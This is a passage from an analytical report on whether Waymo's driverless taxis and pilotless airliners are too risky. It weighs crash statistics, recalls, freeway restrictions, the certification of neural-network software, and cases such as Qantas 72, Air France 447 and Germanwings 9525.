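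The least demanding of the usual thresholds is the average driver. A driverless car meets it by causing less harm per mile than human drivers as a whole do on the same roads. Those drivers include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND, cite alcohol as a factor in 41 per cent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 per cent and fatigue in 2.5 per cent. These factors did not necessarily cause the crashes, but a sober, alert driver is probably much safer than the average.

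British law uses a higher standard for authorising self-driving vehicles, that of a careful and competent driver. The standard covers how a car drives as well as how often it crashes. A competent driver stops for a school bus and obeys a police officer's hand signal, so a car that did not do so could fail the standard even if it rarely crashed.

Waymo compares its cars' ability to avoid collisions with that of an imagined driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard. Researchers can simulate how this driver would have reacted in a particular emergency. But they can't look up a crash rate for such drivers across a whole city, because few people drive like that all the time and nobody records how many miles they drive in that state.

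Some people want an even stricter standard. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, said in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving vehicles should be held to a higher standard. One possible reason is that a company can reduce the risk from thousands of cars by changing its software, whereas nobody can retrain every driver in a city. If the company can provide safety more cheaply, premise 1 requires it to provide more. This is a stronger reason than the lack of consent from strangers who bear the risk of a taxi ride and gain nothing from it. Human drivers also impose risk on strangers, so lack of consent can't by itself explain why machines should do better.

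### The miles needed to prove safety

Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet can drive for years without revealing whether it is safer than people. Kalra and Paddock worked out how long a clean record would have to be. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a driverless fleet were exactly as dangerous, its chance of completing any one mile without a death would be R = 0.9999999891, and its chance of completing n miles without one would be R multiplied by itself n times. To show with confidence C that the fleet is no worse than this, it must drive without a death for:

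n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting that far without a death.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 test cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that test-driving alone could not prove a car safe from causing deaths and injuries before it went on sale. In March, Waymo (2026) reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, a rate that would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months. But Waymo drove those miles carrying passengers, so the public bore the risk while the evidence was being gathered.

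Estimating the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock found that measuring a rate of 1.09 to within 20 per cent would require observing 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an SAE International paper, objects that RAND and two manufacturers relied on the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the formula above. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion figure, because the Gaussian approximation works well with 96 deaths.

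These figures create a problem for any rule that driverless cars must be proved safe before general use. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, modelled the effects of allowing driverless cars once they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, and of waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives over the long term in every set of conditions they tried, and in many cases over half a million more. Even slightly safer cars prevent some deaths in the years before better ones exist, and developers can use what they learn on the road to improve the cars sooner.

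The result depends on two assumptions that a regulator can't take for granted. One is that the public will tolerate the early crashes. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that a backlash against imperfect technology could stop the industry, in which case the cars would never save the later lives. The other is that the regulator can recognise a car that is 10 per cent safer. RAND estimates that demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement in the death rate would take 5 billion miles. A regulator who adopted the early policy would therefore be guessing about deaths, and might admit a car that was slightly worse than the average driver. Large improvements are much easier to detect, especially in injuries, which are far more common than deaths.

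### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo publishes a dashboard comparing its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
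|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |

The rates and reductions come from Waymo. The intervals are calculated from the crash counts implied by its figures, using the exact Poisson method for counts of rare events and treating the human benchmark as known. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. They had about 183 crashes involving any injury, compared with 1,024 expected, and about 80 in which an airbag deployed, compared with 437 expected. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on the fewest crashes.

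To build the benchmark, Waymo's researchers took police crash records and traffic volumes for the counties where the company operates. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis used, leaving out freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense areas. They counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice. This makes the comparison fair, because a collision between a Waymo and another car counts once, against Waymo's mileage alone.

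Police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report every injury that anyone alleges. The researchers therefore assumed that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported and raised the any-injury benchmark to account for them. This correction is uncertain because it comes from national data and may not fit these cities. But without it, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. The other two benchmarks are not corrected for under-reporting, which probably favours the human drivers.

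Other choices favour Waymo. A crash involving an empty taxi can injure fewer people, although the company points out that airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that the reduction in crashes that deploy an airbag is just as large. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is generally more dangerous. Waymo also classifies a serious crash from the police report, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't obtain one. With only 3 serious crashes, one or two missing cases would matter. If there had been 5, the reduction would be 91 per cent.

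Waymo's results vary by city. Its rate of crashes causing any injury is 90 per cent below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65 per cent below it in Los Angeles. It reports no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would be expected to have about two such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than those drivers would have roughly a 15 per cent chance of recording none.

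Waymo's safety advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark, and 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian instead of 93. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 instead of 169, and these make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes. It had 9 head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

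The gap between Waymo and the average driver is large enough to compare Waymo with better-than-average drivers without knowing their exact crash rate. A human would need an injury-crash rate 82 per cent below the average to match Waymo's. If sobriety and attention halved a driver's serious crashes, the benchmark would predict 29 instead of 58, and Waymo's 3 would still be about 90 per cent fewer. An attentive driver might still do better than Waymo in certain situations, because the overall rate averages many kinds of crash.

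### Peer review, insurance claims and independence

Waymo updates the dashboard itself, using methods from papers in peer-reviewed journals. Reviewers have therefore examined the method and the earlier results, but not the figures for all 271.3 million miles. In 2024, Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published an analysis of the first 7.1 million driverless miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of crash types, summarises their results as an 80 per cent lower rate of any-injury crashes and a 55 per cent lower rate of crashes reported to the police. A second paper in 2025 covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Vehicle-to-vehicle collisions at intersections showed the largest reduction. On the dashboard, these collisions still account for the most injury crashes avoided, although single-vehicle crashes have fallen by a slightly larger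 percentage.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check because they don't depend on police reports. Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied third-party liability claims, which people make against those they hold responsible. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A follow-up covered 25 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the follow-up's results as 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims.

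The follow-up also compared Waymo with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, and the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. This makes it unlikely that the taxis look good only because they are newer and better equipped than the average car. Liability claims also reflect harmful failures, the f in the model of supervision, more closely than total crashes do. The dashboard includes crashes that no supervisor in the taxi could have prevented, such as when a speeding driver hits a stationary taxi.

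According to Quartz, critics want more independent evaluation, since much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. They also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped, and that severe crashes are few. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. However, outsiders still depend on the company for the mileage and the first account of each crash.

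A raw count of crashes can make driverless cars look riskier than they are. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) found that 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in California by 19 November involved Waymo. These figures are weak evidence about safety without the number of miles each company drove. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

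### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, saying that its mileage is still too low for a statistically significant comparison. It includes them in the serious-injury category, which contains about three crashes. At most about three crashes can therefore have been fatal, apart from any whose severity Waymo has marked as unknown.

At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 271.3 million miles of human driving would produce about three deaths. Waymo's mileage is just short of the 275 million needed even with no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to nearly 580 million. A death would count even if another driver caused the crash, because the human death rate includes deaths regardless of fault.

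The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a fleet of city taxis because it covers motorcycles, lorries, rural roads and freeways. Motorcyclists die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Kalra and Paddock note that leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate, so a driverless fleet would have to drive more miles to show that it was no worse.

The evidence about deaths is therefore mostly indirect. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The reduction in serious injuries also suggests that there would be fewer deaths, since crashes that cause serious injuries have much in common with fatal ones. But this inference is weaker for rare but unusually deadly failures,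 such as entering a construction site at freeway speed.

### The freeway restriction

Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways because the company has driven too few miles on them for a statistical comparison. Its record on city streets therefore can't show that its cars are safe at higher speeds, among roadworks and police rolling blocks. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that Waymo began its robotaxi service on California freeways in November 2025. A year later, the state ordered Waymo's driverless cars off those freeways.

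On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones in Phoenix, Arizona, six times. The company restricted freeway driving while it made changes. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

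The problem came back in the autumn. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on any state freeway. The DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working.

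According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. The DMV will consider lifting the restriction once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, but continued freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo filed another recall on 19 November and was still developing the remedy the next day. Neither Waymo nor the DMV had given a date for driverless cars to return.

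Waymo says that these closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. This is weak evidence that they were harmless, because there were so few of them. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), citing the filing, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Kalra and Paddock's reasoning about clean records applies here too. Even if almost one incursion in four led to a collision, there would be a 5 per cent chance of eleven in a row without one. A collision at freeway speed with a road worker on foot would very probably be severe.

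The DMV acted on a known fault that endangered identifiable people and that an earlier fix had failed to correct. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's terms, the fault was a latent control gap. The DMV therefore didn't need to show that Waymo crashed more often than human drivers on freeways, and it didn't claim this. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the decision as firmer than earlier ones, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). In the same report, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco maintained that autonomous vehicles remain safer than human drivers, but said that they often can't understand context. These two views are compatible, because a car can crash less often than human drivers overall and still be unacceptable in a particular setting.

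### One fault in every car

A software fault can affect every car running the same release, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one. This makes the danger of driverless cars harder to judge from a long-run average.

Waymo issued a recall after some of its driverless cars drove past stopped school buses. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software also had a feature that kept its cars from obstructing buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and they drove past it.

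The release was in wide use by mid-September, and all 3,067 driving systems in the recall had the fault. Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin counted 19 illegal passes, including one moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

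The fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in this period, according to NPR, so it covered roughly 16 million miles in the eight weeks from that first case until the correction was complete. Waymo's average rate implies about 0.2 serious-injury crashes over that distance. If the fault had doubled that rate, the expected number would still have been only about 0.4, and most likely no such crash would have happened. Companies and regulators can't detect a fault like this quickly from crash records, so they have to look for dangerous behaviour before anyone is hurt.

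Shared software can also speed up correction, since one update can repair every car within days, but only if the repair works. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November because most of the known school-bus violations came after the company said it had completed the remedy. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the NTSB is also investigating.

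The company's other recalls vary in seriousness:

- In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles, after at least seven low-speed crashes into chains, gates and similar barriers between 2022 and 2024. Nobody was hurt.
- In May 2026 it reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records.
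- In November 2026 it filed a recall over officers directing traffic by hand. A taxi had obeyed an officer's signal to stop, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and pulled out into a collision.

The number of recalls is a poor measure of danger. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* explains that federal law requires a manufacturer to file a recall for a safety defect even if it has already fixed the defect. Waymo had updated every car in its 2025 recall months before filing it. Problems that return after a repair are more troubling, as happened with construction zones and may have happened with school buses.

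NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. An average crash rate is little help in judging a single case like this. The useful comparison is with what an attentive driver would have done before and after the child appeared. A careful driver near a school may slow down before any child is visible, so even a car that brakes faster than a human may have been going too fast.

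### Emergency crews and blocked roads

A driverless car can cause harm without hitting anything. If it stops across a junction and delays an ambulance, a patient may die, but the car won't appear in any crash report. Waymo's dashboard includes collisions in which somebody runs into one of its stationary taxis, but not delays to fire engines, ambulances or police. The benchmark has no figure for such delays caused by human drivers either.

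The public evidence consists mainly of incidents. One is the attempt to pass the Highway Patrol's traffic break. CBS News also describes robotaxis that shut down during a power cut in San Francisco and disrupted traffic around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. It reports that in May a Waymo taking a couple home drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. These incidents show that the problem is real, but not how often it occurs per mile or how much harm it causes.

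A power cut can confuse many identical driverless cars at once, just when traffic lights have failed and emergency crews are busiest. Human drivers also get stuck and block junctions, but they are less likely all to stop for the same reason, and a police officer can usually wave them on. Expected harm should include the delays caused by stopped driverless cars, because leaving them out makes the cars look somewhat safer than they are. But these delays would have to do a great deal of harm to cancel out the 841 fewer injury crashes that Waymo reports, and no published figure suggests that they do.

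### Other companies

Waymo has by far the longest driverless record of any company. According to the Los Angeles Times, Tesla, Waymo and Amazon's Zoox all say their technology is safer than human drivers. Supporting that claim requires the number of miles driven with nobody supervising, the number of crashes over those miles and a human benchmark for the same roads. Tesla's data from supervised cars can't substitute for this evidence, because the drivers prevent some crashes and may cause others. The Los Angeles Times also reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, though this is not a finding that the car is dangerous.

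American operators must report driverless crashes to NHTSA, but the reports lack the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers all the companies that file these reports and compares the mix of crash types instead. This can show, for example, that one kind of collision makes up an unusually large share of driverless crashes, but not whether driverless cars crash more or less often, since a safe fleet and a dangerous one could have the same mix.

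Injuries are common enough for a new company to produce useful evidence fairly soon. Americans had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so by Kalra and Paddock's formula a fleet would need to drive about 4 million miles without an injury to show that it was no worse than human drivers. Motional has logged more than a million miles in Las Vegas, which would be too few even if no one had been injured, and safety operators were aboard for some of them.

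Waymo's results can't substitute for the missing results from its competitors, which use different sensors, software and maps, and have their own ways of deciding when a car is ready. A regulator who treated driverless cars as a single technology would judge every new company by the record of the safest one.

### Where the premise holds

Premise 2 is false on city streets of the kind where Waymo has driven most of its miles, if the threshold is the average driver. It is very probably also false if the threshold is a sober, attentive driver, since Waymo's cars would still have fewer serious crashes even if such a driver had half the average number. The evidence doesn't cover driving in snow, which is very rare in the cities in the comparison.

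A stricter threshold could change the answer. If a city required a car to be ten times as safe as the average driver, Waymo would fail on injury crashes, where its rate is five to six times lower than the benchmark. Its rate of serious injuries is about 19 times lower, but that estimate is based on only three crashes, and the true figure could be as low as seven. The city would have to decide which injuries its rule was meant to prevent, and whether a supervisor would reduce them further.

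A careful and competent driver also wouldn't repeatedly pass stopped school buses or ignore lane closures. By that standard, premise 2 may hold in particular situations, even on streets where the overall crash rate is very low. Waymo need not put a person in every car to respond sensibly. It could keep its taxis off roads near schools when buses are running, or out of areas where police are directing traffic, until it has shown that its repairs work.

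Premise 2 holds for now on freeways. The same fault has returned after a repair, the possible collisions are severe, and there is no adequate crash record to offset these concerns. In response, California took the driverless cars off these roads, and Waymo continued testing with people at the wheel.

The premise that driverless cars are too risky is unproven for a new company's cars, and for Waymo's in conditions they have not yet driven in. The lack of a record is a reason to begin with a small area and trained safety drivers, but it is not itself evidence of a high crash rate.

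The Level 2 cars that most people can buy are clearly too risky to drive without human supervision, because they rely on a driver to notice what the system misses. Waymo's record does not justify letting the owner of such a car sleep while it drives.

Waymo's driverless taxis have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, some of which nobody in the taxi could have prevented. Even a perfect human supervisor could therefore prevent fewer than 0.67 crashes per million miles, so a supervisor who caused that many would make the car more dangerous than it is without one.

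## Whether aircraft without pilots are too risky

Waymo needed only a few years to show that its taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do, because human drivers injure people often. Airline crews set a much harder standard to meet. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 8 fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Over the five years from 2021, the average was one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights.

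A single crash can also kill hundreds of people. Of the 394 people who died aboard airliners in 2025, 241 were on Air India 171. A pilotless fleet could go years without a death and then do more harm in one crash than crewed aircraft would have done over the whole period. Unlike a robotaxi, an aircraft in trouble can't stop and wait for help.

### Why test flights cannot prove it

Kalra and Paddock's formula for clean driving records also applies to flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a pilotless airliner has a fatal accident on no more than one flight in 5.6 million, its maker would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. A hundred aircraft making four flights a day each would take about 115 years. The world's airlines together make that many flights in about five months, but those flights carry passengers.

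Regulators set an even lower rate for individual failures. American and European certification rules for large aeroplanes require a catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people in it, to be "extremely improbable". The official guidance defines this as no more than one in a billion per flight hour. According to the guidance, airliners had previously had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and their systems had caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them.

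Showing that a failure happens no more than once in a billion flight hours takes 3 billion flight hours without that failure. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about 3,400 years to fly that long. The world's airline fleet would need 39 years, assuming an average flight of two hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish this level of reliability for flight software.

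Manufacturers rely mostly on analysis to estimate how safe an aircraft is. They measure how often each part fails and install backups so that a single failure will not bring the aircraft down. If each of three computers fails once in 1,000 hours, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if the computers share a weakness that causes just one failure in 100 to affect all three, they will fail together about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

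Separately written programs often share weaknesses. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program, each written separately by different programmers. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Three neural networks trained on similar images could likewise all have trouble with a runway half covered in snow.

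### Why learned software is hard to certify

Engineers develop software for today's airliners under an industry standard called DO-178C. They write down everything the program must do, trace each requirement to the code that carries it out, and run tests that exercise every decision in the code. Regulators accept the rigour of this process in place of a failure rate for the finished program.

A neural network that finds runways in camera images does not fit this process. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a computer adjusted until the network gave the right answers on a collection of example images, and no line of its code defines a runway. Testing every line shows very little, because the same few lines of arithmetic run for every image, whether the answer is right or wrong.

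Mathematicians can prove some things about small neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues studied an experimental system of 45 networks, each with 300 artificial neurons, that advises drones how to avoid collisions. They proved that, for stated ranges of distance, speed and heading, certain networks would never give certain kinds of bad advice. They also found inputs for which a desired property failed. But each network took in only a handful of numbers, whereas a camera image contains millions. Nobody has a mathematical definition of all the images that show a runway, so it is unclear what a proof would have to cover.

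One way around the problem is to have an ordinary, certifiable program check the network and overrule it. If the network steers towards a point that doesn't match the runway's position in the navigation data, the checking program can abandon the landing. This works when the program can recognise the error and has a safe alternative, but less well for the unusual judgements that pilots make, such as which of two contradictory instruments to believe.

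### How often crews save a flight

Removing pilots would prevent their mistakes, but they would no longer be there to handle malfunctions. Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA tried to compare these effects in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019). Worldwide, jet airliners made 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. Investigators commonly attribute up to 80 per cent of accidents to human error, which would be about 310. A working group of regulators and industry experts had estimated that pilots manage a malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights, or about 49 million flights over the decade. On these figures, crews managed a malfunction on about 157,000 flights for every accident attributed to human error.

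This ratio doesn't measure lives saved, because most malfunctions are minor and many would have ended safely if the crew had done nothing. "Human error" includes both harmful interventions and failures to rescue an aircraft that was already in danger, and a pilotless aircraft would avoid only the harmful interventions.

We can use the malfunction estimate without knowing how serious the malfunctions were by comparing it with the recent accident rate. At one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, airlines would have about 7 fatal accidents in 2025's traffic. Even if pilots caused all of them, removing pilots could prevent no more than 7 a year. So if crews save more than 7 flights a year that the automation would have lost, removing them makes flying more dangerous. If malfunctions occur on 20 per cent of flights, there are about 7.7 million a year, and only about one in 1.1 million would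 need to be fatal without a crew to reach 7.

On present aircraft, crews seem very likely to prevent more harm than they cause. An airliner's autopilot disconnects when its sensors disagree too badly, because its designers assumed that a pilot would take over. Without a pilot, some ordinary faults would become fatal. This reasoning applies less to a future aircraft designed from the start to handle those faults without a crew.

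### Qantas flight 72

A flight from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 shows what pilots can face when they take over from a failing automated system. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when one of the three units that supply its computers with speed, altitude and attitude data began sending bursts of false values. The autopilot disconnected and the captain took manual control. The crew then received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast.

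About two minutes later, the flight-control computers accepted false readings that the nose was dangerously high, and pushed it down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick. The aircraft did not respond at first, and it lost 650 feet before he levelled off. Within three minutes the computers pushed the nose down again, and he recovered after losing another 400 feet. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, mostly because they hit the ceiling or cabin fittings. The crew could not tell whether the fault would return, so they diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, and landed by hand.

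Nobody can be certain that the aircraft would have crashed without its pilots, because the false commands were brief and at 37,000 feet it had height to spare. What happened afterwards is stronger evidence that it needed them. The pilots had to work out which warnings to ignore, fly without an autopilot and choose a runway, and an A330 of that design could not have done those things by itself.

The Australian investigators found a flaw in how the computers filtered their data. The filter handled a single false spike, but failed when a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. The investigators knew of no other time the flaw had pushed the nose down in more than 28 million flight hours on that family of aircraft. Airbus could not realistically have found it through test flights.

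### What accident files leave out

Accident files record most of the crashes that pilots cause but very few of those they prevent. Qantas 72 is documented at length because people were hurt, and far fewer people would have heard of it if every passenger had been wearing a seat belt. If a first officer notices that the captain has selected the wrong altitude and says so, the flight lands normally and nobody opens an investigation.

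Holbrook and colleagues argue that safety managers who look only at errors are relying on a small, unrepresentative sample. They propose also collecting information on routine success, and they interviewed pilots and controllers about how they anticipate and deal with problems. These accounts help describe what crews do, but people may overrate their own interventions, so the accounts can't be used to reliably estimate the prevention probability.

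Accident records also leave out the accidents that automation prevents. When an automatic warning keeps two aircraft apart, or a computer stops a pilot from stalling, the flight lands normally and the rescue may go unrecorded. A fair comparison has to allow for the accidents prevented by both pilots and automation, and nobody has a complete count of either.

### Air France 447 and Germanwings 9525

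Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes used to measure its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was otherwise working normally, and holding its attitude and engine power steady would have kept it flying safely. Instead, the first officer at the controls pulled the nose up. The A330 climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. The airspeed readings had returned in under a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit too late to save the aircraft. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

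The pilot's action turned a brief sensor fault into a crash, so this is close to a pure case of harmful intervention. However, the automation had also stopped flying the aircraft. A pilotless aircraft would have avoided this crash only if its designers had included a way to fly without airspeed data, such as holding the last safe attitude and power. Engineers could do that fairly easily for this fault now that they know about it, but Qantas 72 shows why they can't count on having anticipated the next one.

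IATA describes loss of control in flight, the category that includes Air France 447, as a leading cause of deaths, although there were no such accidents in 2025. Pilots are not always to blame for these accidents. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the crews fought an automatic system that kept pushing the nose down.

Germanwings flight 9525 is a much clearer case of a human causing harm. On 24 March 2015, the captain left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot locked the door, set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet and flew the Airbus A320 into a French mountainside, killing all 150 people on board. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft, and the autopilot followed the settings he had chosen. The reinforced door kept the captain from stopping him.

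A pilotless airliner would remove the danger of a pilot deliberately crashing it, though someone with access to its control centre or software could still do harm, possibly to more than one aircraft. Reducing the crew from two to one would increase the danger from pilots. The co-pilot acted when he was alone, and leaving one pilot at the controls for hours would give anyone with the same intent the same opportunity.

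### EASA's study of one pilot in the cruise

Europe has come closest to testing the removal of a pilot. European rules require two pilots on all commercial jets and on any other commercial aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied between 2019 and 2022 for permission to fly large aircraft with one pilot in the cockpit during the cruise while the other rests. Both pilots would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. The industry calls this "extended minimum-crew operations".

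The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to find out whether leaving one pilot alone at the controls for part of a flight would be as safe as having two throughout. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines the results of literature reviews, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. In European crews, one pilot may already nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, then take 20 minutes to wake up properly, while the other flies. The new arrangement would extend this practice, leaving the other pilot alone for two to two and a half hours.

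In the first experiment in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), nine crews used an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. They faced two emergencies that began with one pilot alone. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed. The lone pilot could call back the other pilot, who returned about two minutes later but was not supposed to help until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess after sleep.

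Five of the nine pilots dealing with the sick passenger waited until the heart attack to call for help, and some said that in real life they would have hesitated even longer before waking a captain. One decided to divert to Lisbon without noticing that crosswinds had closed the airport, and realised his mistake only when he explained the plan to his returning colleague. During the hydraulic failure, another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed because a second alarm sounded. Two pilots rated their mental workload at 10 out of 10, while one rated his near zero. The 15-minute recovery period mostly failed as a safeguard, since more than half of the returning pilots began helping before it ended.

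The second experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, let the resting pilots actually sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia" and Task 6*, planned to test ten crews twice but recruited only five, who came once each. The crews arrived at three in the morning. For three crews, the researchers announced an airport closure 67 minutes into the rest period, so that the flying pilot had to wake the other. Three minutes later, they simulated an engine fire. The other two crews finished the rest period normally and faced the same fire 40 minutes after it ended.

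The recently woken crews dealt with the fire just as quickly. But one of the three woken pilots did not consider himself fit to act, and the captain handled the fire alone, with greater effort. The captains also grew more tired and bored while flying alone, and Zon and Roelen report that several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots doze off on ordinary flights too. The Brussels Times' *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of the 7,200 pilots surveyed for the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, had experienced a microsleep on duty in the previous month. Pilots who answer a union's fatigue survey may be more tired than average. Still, a second pilot matters more if the first is likely to doze off.

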